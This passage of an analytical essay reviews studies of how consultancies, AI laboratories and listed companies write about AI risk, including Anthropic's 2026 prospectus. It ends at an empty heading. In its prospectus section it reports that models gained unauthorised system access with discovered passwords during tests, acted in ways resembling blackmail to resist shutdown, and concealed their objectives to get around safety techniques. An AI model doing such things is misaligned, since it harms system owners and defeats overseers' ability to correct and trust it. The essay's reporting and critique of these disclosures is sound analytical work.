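Elmholdt and colleagues (2025), in the journal *AI and Society*, compared how politicians, high-reputation consultancies and Reddit users present AI. They found that the consultancies present it mainly as a business opportunity. Comparing them with the other two groups helps show whether this framing is particular to consultancies. But the groups write for different purposes. Consultancies publish reports to win clients, while Reddit users mostly argue with one another unpaid, so some of the difference probably reflects those purposes rather than different views of AI.

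Two master's theses look at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which sell consulting as well as audits. One of them, Bruno and Skoglund's *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four* (University of Gothenburg, 2024), identifies twelve themes in the firms' reports on AI. Several are reasons to adopt AI, such as competitive advantage, innovation and productivity. Others are conditions for adopting it well, such as good data, governance and trained staff. The firms treat two everyday risks, cybersecurity and data privacy, as paramount challenges, but another theme presents AI as a tool for managing risk.

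None of the twelve themes is loss of control or extinction. Bruno and Skoglund were looking for whatever themes the reports contained, so this is fairly good evidence that neither subject is prominent in them. The reports could still mention either subject briefly under a broader theme such as ethics. The list of themes also doesn't show how much space each one gets.

*Auditing Financial Statements of Clients Using High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hadaoui, 2026), a thesis from Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, sorts passages from three documents per firm into five categories drawn from auditing theory and counts them. The documents were published between 2023 and 2025 and total 699 pages.

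| Category | Coded passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance and assurance | 5,210 | 60% |
| Use of AI and other technology in audits | 1,641 | 19% |
| Benefits for audits | 836 | 10% |
| Audit risk | 795 | 9% |
| Professional scepticism | 180 | 2% |

The last two categories, audit risk and professional scepticism, do not cover harm to the public from AI. Audit risk is the danger that auditors approve accounts containing a serious error, and professional scepticism is the auditor's habit of questioning evidence. The codebook had no category for extinction, so Hadaoui's figures would not show it even if the firms mentioned it often.

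The 9% figure does not show how much of the Big Four's writing about AI concerns its dangers. Passages about human oversight or monitoring count as governance, although their purpose is to prevent harm. The choice of documents also favoured governance. Nine of the twelve are audit quality or transparency reports, and Hadaoui notes that transparency reports often follow disclosure rules and emphasise governance systems. Hadaoui excluded purely promotional documents, which would presumably say more about benefits.

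There are more than twelve coded passages to a page, in documents that Hadaoui sometimes chose simply because they mention AI or technology, so many of the governance passages are probably about how the firms run their audits in general. Every passage on benefits comes from Deloitte, which supplied 387 of the 699 pages. It is hard to believe that the nine documents from the other three firms, including a KPMG report devoted to AI in auditing, mention no benefits, and Hadaoui advises caution about the zero counts.

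Hadaoui also looked at which codes appeared in the same passages. Within audit risk, the strongest link was between human oversight and accounting estimates, followed by the link between data analytics and the use of specialists. Bias, opaque models and model failure had only weak links to other risks. Hadaoui infers that the firms present AI risk as something familiar audit methods can handle, though the strongest link rests on just 12 passages. This framing resembles the advice about permissions and logs that consultants give on AI agents.

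Newspapers, like people with something to sell, concentrate on the present. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed AI coverage in three leading US daily newspapers and found it mostly cautious, with more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. The tone was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, which suggests that commercial sources make coverage more favourable.

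### Extreme risk in the laboratories' texts

De and colleagues studied OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they chose for their share of the chatbot market. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and took the top 25 results for each company. The 75 documents, which they finished collecting in July 2025, consist of 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

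The risks in these documents range from toxicity, bias and misinformation to biological weapons and systems that act against their designers' intentions. Anthropic mentions models that express a desire for power, and Google discusses deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its goals conflict with its instructions and deliberately bypasses the safeguards. The companies compare their safety work to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Google also uses everyday examples, such as a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet because its objective is to remove visible dirt quickly.

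De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, a duty to prevent future harm, from accountability, an obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. The companies accept some responsibility themselves and assign more to governments, researchers and users. Google, for example, warns users against trusting a system too much. The companies are much vaguer about who is accountable when harm occurs. Google advises governments to be cautious about changing liability law, saying that bad rules might place unfair blame or stifle innovation. Anthropic wants regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. OpenAI writes that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", which is true but also prepares readers for failures after release.

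The evidence on accountability is persuasive about the documents themselves. Their vague wording shows what the companies avoided promising in public, but not that they are beyond being held to account. Liability for a harm depends on courts, contracts and regulators, and a company is unlikely to settle it in a blog post.

Another of the study's judgements fits its own evidence less well. De and colleagues write that the companies' metaphors evoke mostly hypothetical threats and leave practical mitigation largely unaddressed. But they also report that the same documents discuss a good deal of mitigation, including attacks on models by the companies' own testers, filters against forbidden answers and a system that looks for coordinated misuse, though these measures may not be adequate.

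*Rizika umělé inteligence v diskurzu technologických firem* ("Artificial intelligence risks in the discourse of technology companies", 2026), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague, analysed 143 texts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published on their websites. The companies use the word "risk" very often, yet the thesis concludes that they also push risks aside in various ways, which helps them co-opt their critics. They adopt the criticism but drop the parts that could threaten their position or the way AI is now developed. For example, a company might promise to reduce bias while ignoring the critics' demand for a say in whether it releases the product at all.

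If that is right, counting mentions of risk could mislead, since a company can talk about danger constantly and still make it seem less of a problem. But the research question was which practices the companies use to marginalise or co-opt criticism. That wording leaves little room for the possibility that a company sometimes accepts a criticism and acts on it. Telling the two apart would require evidence about what the companies did afterwards.

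Molina Avila's dissertation examines Sam Altman's testimony to a US Senate hearing in May 2023, two video interviews from that year and the safety pages on OpenAI's website as they stood in June 2024. On one page, OpenAI says that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems but could also lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Molina Avila argues that this pairing makes advanced AI seem necessary and OpenAI trustworthy, and that bias, disinformation and exploited workers get only brief mentions.

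Molina Avila found the interviews by searching YouTube for "OpenAI on risks" and analysed only the parts of the hearing that fitted the research theme. This selection can show how OpenAI talks about danger, but not how much of its communication is about danger. Some of the quotations also support the argument poorly. Altman told the senators that GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs", which states an everyday harm quite bluntly, though he promised that better jobs would follow. In another text, OpenAI says it wants to move discussion of risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios to concrete measurements". Molina Avila reads this as playing down present harms because the text then discusses anticipating what lies ahead.

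The dissertation openly takes a feminist standpoint and uses a method that sides with dominated groups against dominant ones. Molina Avila says that concern about future AI and action on present harms are compatible, and objects to the way companies talk about the two. Declaring a standpoint is honest, and it doesn't change what OpenAI said. But a few well-chosen quotations can't establish that talk of extinction obscures present harms, because that claim depends on how much companies discuss each subject and how this affects their audience.

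The problem is more obvious in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which examines 14 texts by leading AI executives from 2017 to 2025. It looks for a belief system defined partly as "excessive trust" in technology's superiority at solving social problems. An analyst who finds this belief in a text has already judged the trust excessive, so the finding is not evidence that the trust is excessive.

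### Do advisers and laboratories really differ?

These studies suggest that advisers write about opportunity and governance, while laboratories also write about extreme risk. Part of this is well supported. OpenAI's sentence about extinction shows that at least one laboratory publishes such warnings. Business opportunity was prominent in the advisers' texts studied by Elmholdt and colleagues and by Bruno and Skoglund, and Hadaoui found a great deal about governance, even allowing for the documents that favour it.

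The size of the contrast could come from how researchers gathered the two sets of texts. De and colleagues searched the laboratories' websites for words like "harm" and "safety", while Hadaoui looked for documents about auditing. A company's safety pages will mention catastrophe more often than an accountant's transparency report, even if the two companies hold identical views. A fairer test would compare the laboratories' sales pages with the consultancies', and each group's essays on the future of AI with the other's.

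There are hints that the readership matters more than the kind of company. De and colleagues quote a document in which OpenAI addresses an everyday concern, reassuring business customers that it doesn't train models on their organisation's data by default. The researchers had considered including Microsoft but dropped it because most of its documents addressed other businesses. This was reasonable for a study of what companies tell the public, but it removed the material that would show how a large AI vendor describes risk to corporate buyers. IBM's article on superalignment is a small piece of evidence in the other direction, since IBM sells to businesses and the article discusses an extreme risk at length.

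The laboratories and the accounting firms both write at length about governance, including their committees, policies and testing. They differ more in the size of the danger they are willing to mention than in the remedy they recommend.

None of the studies supports the stronger claim that laboratories write more about extreme risk than about everyday harm. De and colleagues list both kinds but do not compare how often each appears. The studies also do not cover recent months, since all of them draw on texts from before the calls for a slowdown in September 2026. Those calls made the subject much harder for advisers to overlook.

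### The missing count and how to make it

No published study appears to have compared how often consultancies' reports and vendors' blogs mention existential and everyday risks. Researchers do study consultancies' publications. *Easy to read, easier to write* (2025), for instance, deals with the politics of AI in their trade research. Vendors' explainers and trainers' courses seem to have received much less attention, although managers often find them first.

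Such a study would begin with a list of publishers, grouped into consultancies, analyst firms, software vendors, trade magazines and trainers. Researchers would then randomly sample each group's articles on AI from every quarter since January 2023. That period includes the months before the extinction statement of May 2023 and would allow a comparison before and after September 2026. The sample should cover articles on AI in general, because searching only for "risk" or "safety" would again show only what publishers say once they have chosen to discuss danger. Researchers would also need archived copies of any pages that publishers have since revised.

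Coders would mark every passage that describes a harm and answer the same questions about each.

| Question | Codes | Rule for hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the harm? | Everyday; large but recoverable; existential; unclear | Go by the outcome described. The word "existential" is not enough. |
| Does AI escape its operators' control? | Yes; no; unclear | Code this separately from size, so that a rogue invoicing agent is not a catastrophe. |
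| What is the writer's stance? | Asserts it; reports others' views; plays it down; rejects it | A dismissal is still a mention. |
| Does the writer explain how it could happen? | Yes; no | Citing a film or an open letter is not an explanation. |
| What remedy follows? | One for this harm; one for a different harm; none | Write the remedy down before judging whether it fits. |
| Does the publisher sell that remedy? | Yes; no; unclear | A different person checks this afterwards. |

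The category of large but recoverable harm is needed because much of the argument is about cases between everyday harm and existential danger, such as the botnet in Amodei's warning. Without it, coders would have to assign these cases to one of the two extremes, and their choice could decide the result. Coders should also work from copies without the publisher's name, since someone who knows that a vendor sells governance software may read the whole text as a sales pitch.

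Existential risk will probably be rare in the sample, which makes agreement between coders deceptively easy. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 passages as existential but have only one of those passages in common. They still agree on 92 of the 100, because both left 91 unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

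Two people who each marked 5% of passages at random would agree on 90.5% of them. With observed agreement of 92%, kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The coders have agreed little more than chance would predict on the category that matters most, so they would have to rewrite its definition and try again. A language model could later do much of the coding if it first matched careful human coders on a test set with many existential passages.

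The researchers also need a larger sample when a subject is rare. If 5% of vendors' articles mention existential risk, a random sample of 400 would put the figure between roughly 3% and 7%. That is precise enough to show that the subject is uncommon, but only about 20 of the articles would show how vendors write about it. The researchers could find more by searching the rest of the collection for words such as "extinction" and "superintelligence", as long as they left those articles out when estimating how common the subject is.

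The same coders should also read a random sample of the pages that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google write for corporate customers. If those pages mentioned extinction as rarely as the consultancies' reports do, audience would be a better explanation than type of company for the contrast between consultancies and AI companies.

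## What listed companies tell investors about AI risk

A listed company that plays down a danger in its annual report runs a greater legal risk than a software vendor that does so in a blog post. If the report, filed on Form 10-K, gives a false or incomplete account of the company's risks, the company can face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, or a lawsuit by shareholders. Its executives can even face criminal charges. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SEC took 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year.

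Filings are therefore a useful comparison with marketing, but they cover a narrower range of risks, because a company has to disclose only what is material to its own investors. If its software puts other companies' employees out of work, it may not have to disclose that.

Warnings also protect the company that gives them. Except in an initial public offering, US law shields companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as the forecasts came with meaningful cautionary statements. So lawyers have a good reason to list many risks and little reason to estimate how likely each one is. A risk can appear in a 10-K because somebody might sue over it, even if no director worries about it.

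The SEC has mostly warned companies against overselling AI. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, repeatedly cautioned companies against "AI-washing", meaning exaggerated or misleading claims about their use of AI. In 2024 SEC staff asked companies to define what they mean by AI, describe risks specific to their business and back up their claims. In Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), Diana Connor and Adrienna Huffman of the consultancy Brattle counted 23 AI-related cases that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most involved sham share offerings or promotional schemes, and only three involved public companies, all small. Shareholders have sued some companies for revealing too little about the risks of the AI they use, but such lawsuits are still uncommon.

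### More than 30,000 annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024, for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "AGI". For each term, they recorded whether it appeared in the Business section, where a company explains what it does, or under Risk Factors, where it lists what could go wrong.

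The share of companies that mention AI among their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Nearly all of the growth came after 2022, when the share was still about 6%. The share that mention AI in the Business section grew much more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%.

The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand and found only two that had nothing to do with AI. They didn't measure how many relevant sentences the search missed, so the true share may be a little higher. But the 43% includes every company with even one AI term under Risk Factors. The researchers later read 495 of the sentences they had found there and discarded 51 as headings or vague remarks like "we use AI".

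About a quarter of all companies (26%) mention AI as a risk but not as part of their business. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think the SEC's campaign against AI-washing may help explain why risk mentions outnumber business mentions. A simpler explanation is that AI can harm companies that don't use it, for example when thieves use it in cyberattacks. The researchers looked closely at 20 of these companies, including the retailers Kohl's and AutoZone, and 12 mentioned risks that fell in the cyberattack category.

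### Fifty companies, sentence by sentence

To find out what kinds of risk companies describe, the researchers chose 50 of the reports for 2024. Twenty came from randomly selected companies and ten from the largest US technology companies. The other twenty came from randomly selected companies that mentioned AI as a risk for the first time that year but did not mention it in their Business section. After the discards, 444 sentences remained.

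Two researchers independently sorted every sentence into one or more of four categories. Legal risks included new regulation and copyright claims, while competitive risks included falling behind rivals or spending heavily to keep up. Reputational risk had no subdivisions. The researchers called everything else societal risk, which covered bias, privacy, misinformation, misuse and technical failure. They divided this category further using a classification of AI risks developed at MIT.

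The coders agreed well on societal and legal risks (Cohen's kappa of 0.82 and 0.80) and less well on competitive risks (0.60). They agreed on 95.5% of the sentences for reputational risk, the highest rate of any category, but kappa was only 0.75 because the category is rare.

The study reports these averages for the number of sentences per filing:

| Group | Legal | Competitive | Societal | Reputational |
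|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random companies | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 largest technology companies | 17 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 companies that mention AI only as a risk | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Overall | 11 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The numbers can't be averages over all 50 filings. An average of eleven sentences on legal risk per filing would total 550, but the whole sample has only 444 sentences. Perhaps the researchers left out filings that never mention a given risk, but they don't explain the discrepancy. The overall figures also match a simple average of the three rows above them, which would give the ten technology giants as much weight as each group of twenty. The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers, because legal risk comes first and reputational risk last in every group.

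Companies often describe a harm to other people as a cost to themselves. Cognizant, which sells technology services, mentions bias in AI because testing for it takes "significant investment" and could reduce profit margins. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, describes the European Union's AI Act as a source of administrative costs and penalties. The fund also admits that neither its sponsor nor the companies it invests in can fully check how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

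The coders found no disclosures about dangerous AI capabilities, workers losing their jobs to AI, environmental damage, or the risks of several AI systems acting together. The researchers' tally also has no entry for AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, the category closest to loss of control. One randomly chosen company came close to the subject of jobs in a disclosure that the coders put under the devaluation of human effort.

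A sample this small can easily miss a rare subject. If 5% of all companies mentioned dangerous capabilities, a random 20 would include none of them about 36% of the time. The coding scheme could also hide a few cases, because it puts cyberattacks, weapons and "mass harm" in one category. The companies' examples suggest that nearly all entries in that category are about ordinary hacking. For example, the energy technology company Baker Hughes warns that attackers are using more sophisticated tools, including AI.

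The silence of the ten technology companies is more telling. They are the largest in the country, so chance in sampling can't explain it, and they include Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which build advanced AI models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the coders found nothing about dangerous capabilities in Alphabet's annual report for the following year. Its lawyers may have decided that the subject wasn't material to investors because Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising, and they may also have preferred not to raise it.

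Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observed that the large technology companies often seem to attribute societal harm to third parties, for instance to people who misuse a model or to faulty data from elsewhere. The companies rarely acknowledge that they build and release the systems involved. Meta, for example, warns that it may lack "insight into, or control over" what third parties do with AI. The warning is accurate, because Meta had released models for anyone to download, but Meta chose to release them. IBM's explainer on AI safety similarly presents criminals as the only people who actively do harm. The researchers didn't count how often companies shift blame or use vague standard wording, so both observations rest on the team's reading of the 50 filings.

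Earlier research gives another reason not to treat a company's silence about AI risk as a sign of safety. Studies of climate and cybersecurity disclosures found that companies tended to say little about these risks until regulators pressed them. With AI, regulators have mainly pressed companies to advertise the technology honestly.

### Why other counts are higher

Three other counts cover only the S&P 500, an index of about 500 of the largest listed US companies. Their percentages are much higher than 43%.

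| Source | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All that file a 10-K | An AI term under Risk Factors, reports for 2024 | 43% |
| Bloomberg Government | S&P 500 | An AI term anywhere, reports for 2024 | 444 companies |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI as a material risk, reports available by 15 August 2025 | 72% |
| Autonomy Institute | S&P 500 | AI risks added or expanded within a year, published July 2025 | 380 companies |

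The third row comes from *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, a press release from The Conference Board, a research organisation whose members are mostly large companies. The fourth comes from *Their capital at risk* (Greaves, 2025), a report for the Autonomy Institute, which researches work and the economy. Greaves used language models to extract the risks from the filings.

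Company size explains much of the gap. Big companies have more lawyers and are more likely to use AI, while the 7,000 in the Maastricht study include small banks and investment funds. The dates differ less than they appear to, because most of the reports that The Conference Board assigns to 2025 describe 2024, the year Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues assign them to.

The counts also depend on definitions. Connor and Huffman have the highest total because they included companies that mention AI only as a product they sell. Greaves counted companies that changed what they say about AI risk, even by adding one sentence to an old warning, so the 380 exclude companies that have repeated the same warning for years. Yet those 380 make up about 76% of the index, slightly more than the 72% that The Conference Board found to report AI as a risk at all, so the two organisations must have defined "AI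 risk" differently.

The studies also differ on which risks are prominent. Reputational risk comes last in the Maastricht study but first for The Conference Board, which found it in 38% of companies, ahead of cybersecurity at 20%. This is mostly because they label risks differently. The Conference Board counts failed AI projects, chatbots that give customers inappropriate answers and privacy breaches as reputational risks, while the Maastricht coders had separate categories for technical failure and privacy. They also counted sentences, so one long passage on copyright weighs more than ten companies' passing remarks about their brand.

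Greaves found that companies rarely report risks to jobs, despite public concern about them. But mentions of other everyday risks grew quickly. Within a year, the number of companies citing bias in AI rose from 70 to 146, and the number citing deepfakes (convincing fake images, voices or videos) rose from 16 to 40.

The Conference Board's list has no entry for extinction or for AI that escapes human control. The closest entry is uncertainty over who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, which is part of a group of legal risks that six companies mention. None of the four counts includes reports filed in 2026. In early 2027, most companies will publish their first annual reports since the calls for a slowdown in September 2026.

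### Extinction among Anthropic's risk factors

On 10 September 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) listed some joke risk factors. The first was that the company could not guarantee its products wouldn't bring about the collapse of civilisation. Anthropic published its actual risk factors on 26 October, telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

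ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence, which opens with "Concerns have been raised" and attributes the concerns to people inside Anthropic as well as to other researchers, regulators, policymakers and industry participants. The sentence makes catastrophe conditional on a lack of appropriate safeguards and describes the danger as greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise the systems, or let them operate with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic also writes that AI systems are already becoming more autonomous, which brings them closer to meeting one of these conditions.

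The same part of the prospectus also covers much more ordinary problems. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article, Barbara Ortutay (2026) reports that Anthropic might lose key staff, run into regulatory obstacles or fail to get enough computing power. It depends on a few large customers, including Microsoft and SpaceX, and local people may oppose the data centres it needs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, adds Amodei's reputation and a legal fight with the Pentagon, which labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

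Anthropic describes the consequences of very different dangers in much the same terms. It writes that if its models develop faster than its safety measures, the result could be safety incidents, regulatory intervention or reputational harm, which "could adversely affect our business". It adds that a serious accident at another laboratory could also hurt Anthropic by provoking a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses". The form exists to tell investors how they might lose money, so even threats to humanity are described as business risks, which is a strange way to discuss them.

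Reporters emphasized the length of Anthropic's list of risks. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also competes with Anthropic in AI. Anthropic's section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, an Axios article by Mills (2026). But Meta went public in 2012, as Facebook, and risk sections may have grown since. The same chart lists 50,400 words for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers. Most of Anthropic's extra pages can't be about extinction, since the company also has to explain the Pentagon dispute and, by Mills's figure, $750 billion in computing commitments.

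Anthropic's disclosure differs from the annual reports more clearly in content than in length. Anthropic reports the kind of risk that the Maastricht coders couldn't find, saying that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people who want to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also describes its own systems, whereas the large technology companies preferred to write about third parties. Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that these models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

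Other disclosures concern loss of control more directly. AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, sometimes while trying to resist a shutdown. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic concedes that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. The company also relies on its models for a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

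These passages are much more specific than anything the Maastricht researchers quote. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the prospectus came almost two years after the period those annual reports cover, and AI improved enormously in between. Anthropic also sells little besides AI, so it can't easily leave out a danger that Alphabet's lawyers could call immaterial to an advertising business.

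### A disaster too large to insure

Anthropic tells investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers pay claims from limited reserves and rely on disasters not striking all their customers at once, which would no longer hold if an AI system failed or attacked everywhere at the same time.

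A business reader can act on this sentence, unlike the one about humanity. A company that uses Anthropic's models can ask who would pay for a very large failure. Perhaps nobody would, so the company can then examine its contracts and its own insurance. The passage applies even to failures far short of extinction.

The trade press picked up the warning at once, and for insurers it raised the question of what their policies cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) set it beside more familiar liabilities, including uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit, and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover. A day later, *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Liberty's head of cyber insurance had called the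 warning "a signal".

### Candid or muted

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. Ortutay quotes Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Research, who praises the transparency that US markets require of every listed company. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, who says companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

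In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treats most alignment problems as prosaic. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger "quite a lot" because it wants credit for a great mission while sounding as normal as possible.

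The objection about grammar holds for the sentence on extinction. Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised", which doesn't tell readers whether it thinks those concerns are right. IBM's explainer does the same with "experts also worry", though Anthropic includes its own staff among the worried. Anthropic is more direct about loss of control, writing in its own voice that "there is a risk" of AI systems taking harmful actions at scale without human intervention.

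Mowshowitz's charge that alignment problems come across as prosaic is less convincing. A model that hides its objectives while helping to write the company's safety research is not prosaic, even if the wording is flat. Mowshowitz may mean the tone, or the many pages that present alignment as one business cost among others.

The sentence also gives no probability, which is a more serious gap. Investors are supposed to weigh how likely an event is against how bad it would be, and they can't tell from "could pose" whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million. Nolan reports that Amodei, who runs the company, has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, even though a lawyer might say that nobody can defend a number like that in court.

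The filing is more candid than what other companies tell investors, but more muted than what Anthropic's leaders have said elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) made the second comparison a day later in *AI #192*, citing the difference between the company's messaging to investors and its other rhetoric as one lesson of the filing.

Anthropic's leaders seem to vary how they describe the danger even when no securities law applies, so lawyers may not fully explain the difference. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview from September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res is the username of Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction from AI for many years. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to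 an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares is a determined critic of the company and chose the clip to make a point.

Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing offers little to people who will never own the shares, and proposes a second prospectus about the risks to the public. This is really a criticism of the law. Anthropic does mention harms to society, including surveillance by authoritarian governments and the concentration of wealth and power, but the law doesn't require it to estimate them in a prospectus or explain who will bear them.

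The warnings didn't stop people from buying. Trading began on 19 November, and nine days later *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a public company worth $1 trillion. Nobody can know what the shares would have sold for without the sentence about humanity. But a warning of extinction gives shareholders little to act on, and investors had heard such warnings from Anthropic for years.

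### OpenAI and SpaceX

One prospectus can't show how AI developers in general describe extinction to investors. OpenAI's would be the obvious comparison, since the company has published warnings that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies had filed for share offerings, called for a global slowdown and released new flagship models within the same fortnight. But a company can file confidentially at first, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have made its prospectus public yet.

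For SpaceX, the Associated Press compared only page counts. A short risk section could still mention existential risk, since Anthropic did so in just 61 words. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes", which implies that SpaceX's warnings were milder, but Mills doesn't quote them.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised it. The same nonprofit was behind the 2023 statement on extinction, which Anthropic's Amodei signed.

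The blunt, three-sentence statement says that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, despite its own warnings that such AI might slip out of people's control and leave power in few hands. The statement also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety gave details in its announcement, including Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally if necessary, and its lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

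The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist and Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Some want AI development to stop, and others, like Guillaume Verdon, want it to go as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says the coalition's members "disagree on almost everything".

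The mix of signatories makes the statement hard to dismiss as the work of one faction, but also harder to interpret, because people can sign the same sentence for incompatible reasons. Somebody who fears extinction may think that Anthropic is moving too fast, while an accelerationist may mainly dislike its support for regulation. Some signatories are famous for mathematics or fiction, such as the novelist Joanne Harris, which doesn't qualify them to judge a laboratory's safety practices. The list is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic has spread widely, but weak evidence about how safe its models are.

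The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Three weeks before that statement, Mowshowitz described self-improvement as the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus, and reported the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals without self-improvement. The prospectus also includes the warning. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's admission that, with models now contributing to its research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

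The accusation is therefore accurate about what Anthropic told investors, though a prospectus is supposed to disclose both the plan and its danger. Whether the plan is reckless depends on whether Anthropic is right in its usual defence that others would build the same technology anyway, with less care. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and "avoid its dangers". McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect the stock market to test that commitment. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

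## Explanations from incentives

Commercial interests might explain why business writers concentrate on everyday AI risk, but critics disagree about whose interests matter and which risks those interests lead people to emphasize. Advisers may stress the risks they sell remedies for. Vendors may play down the risk of extinction so that customers keep buying and governments don't regulate them. AI laboratories may exaggerate it, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful. Writers may also concentrate on everyday risks simply because managers can do something about them.

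Outsiders rarely see how a firm chooses the subject of an article or what its editors cut, so the evidence about motives is nearly always indirect. The best available test is to work out what each explanation predicts that the others don't, and compare those predictions with what companies sell, say and do.

### What a motive cannot settle

Readers can't determine whether AI threatens humanity from anyone's motives. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. If a writer gives an argument, readers can check its premises without knowing who pays the writer.

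Interests matter more when readers can't check the argument and have to rely on the speaker's judgement. They then need to ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this exact:

odds after the statement = odds before × (chance of the statement if the claim is true / chance of the statement if the claim is false)

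Suppose a vendor has a 90% chance of saying that fears of extinction are overblown if they are, and an 80% chance if they aren't, because it still has products to sell. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, so the vendor's statement would move a reader who was 50% sure that the fears are overblown to only about 53%. An expert with no stake in the matter might have a 90% chance of saying the same thing if it were true and a 30% chance if it were false. That ratio is 3, which would move the same reader to 75%.

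The vendor's statement is almost worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the claim less likely to be true. A reader who learns that a source has a stake in a claim should therefore give the statement less weight without assuming the claim is false. The same applies to a laboratory's warning.

### Selling the remedy

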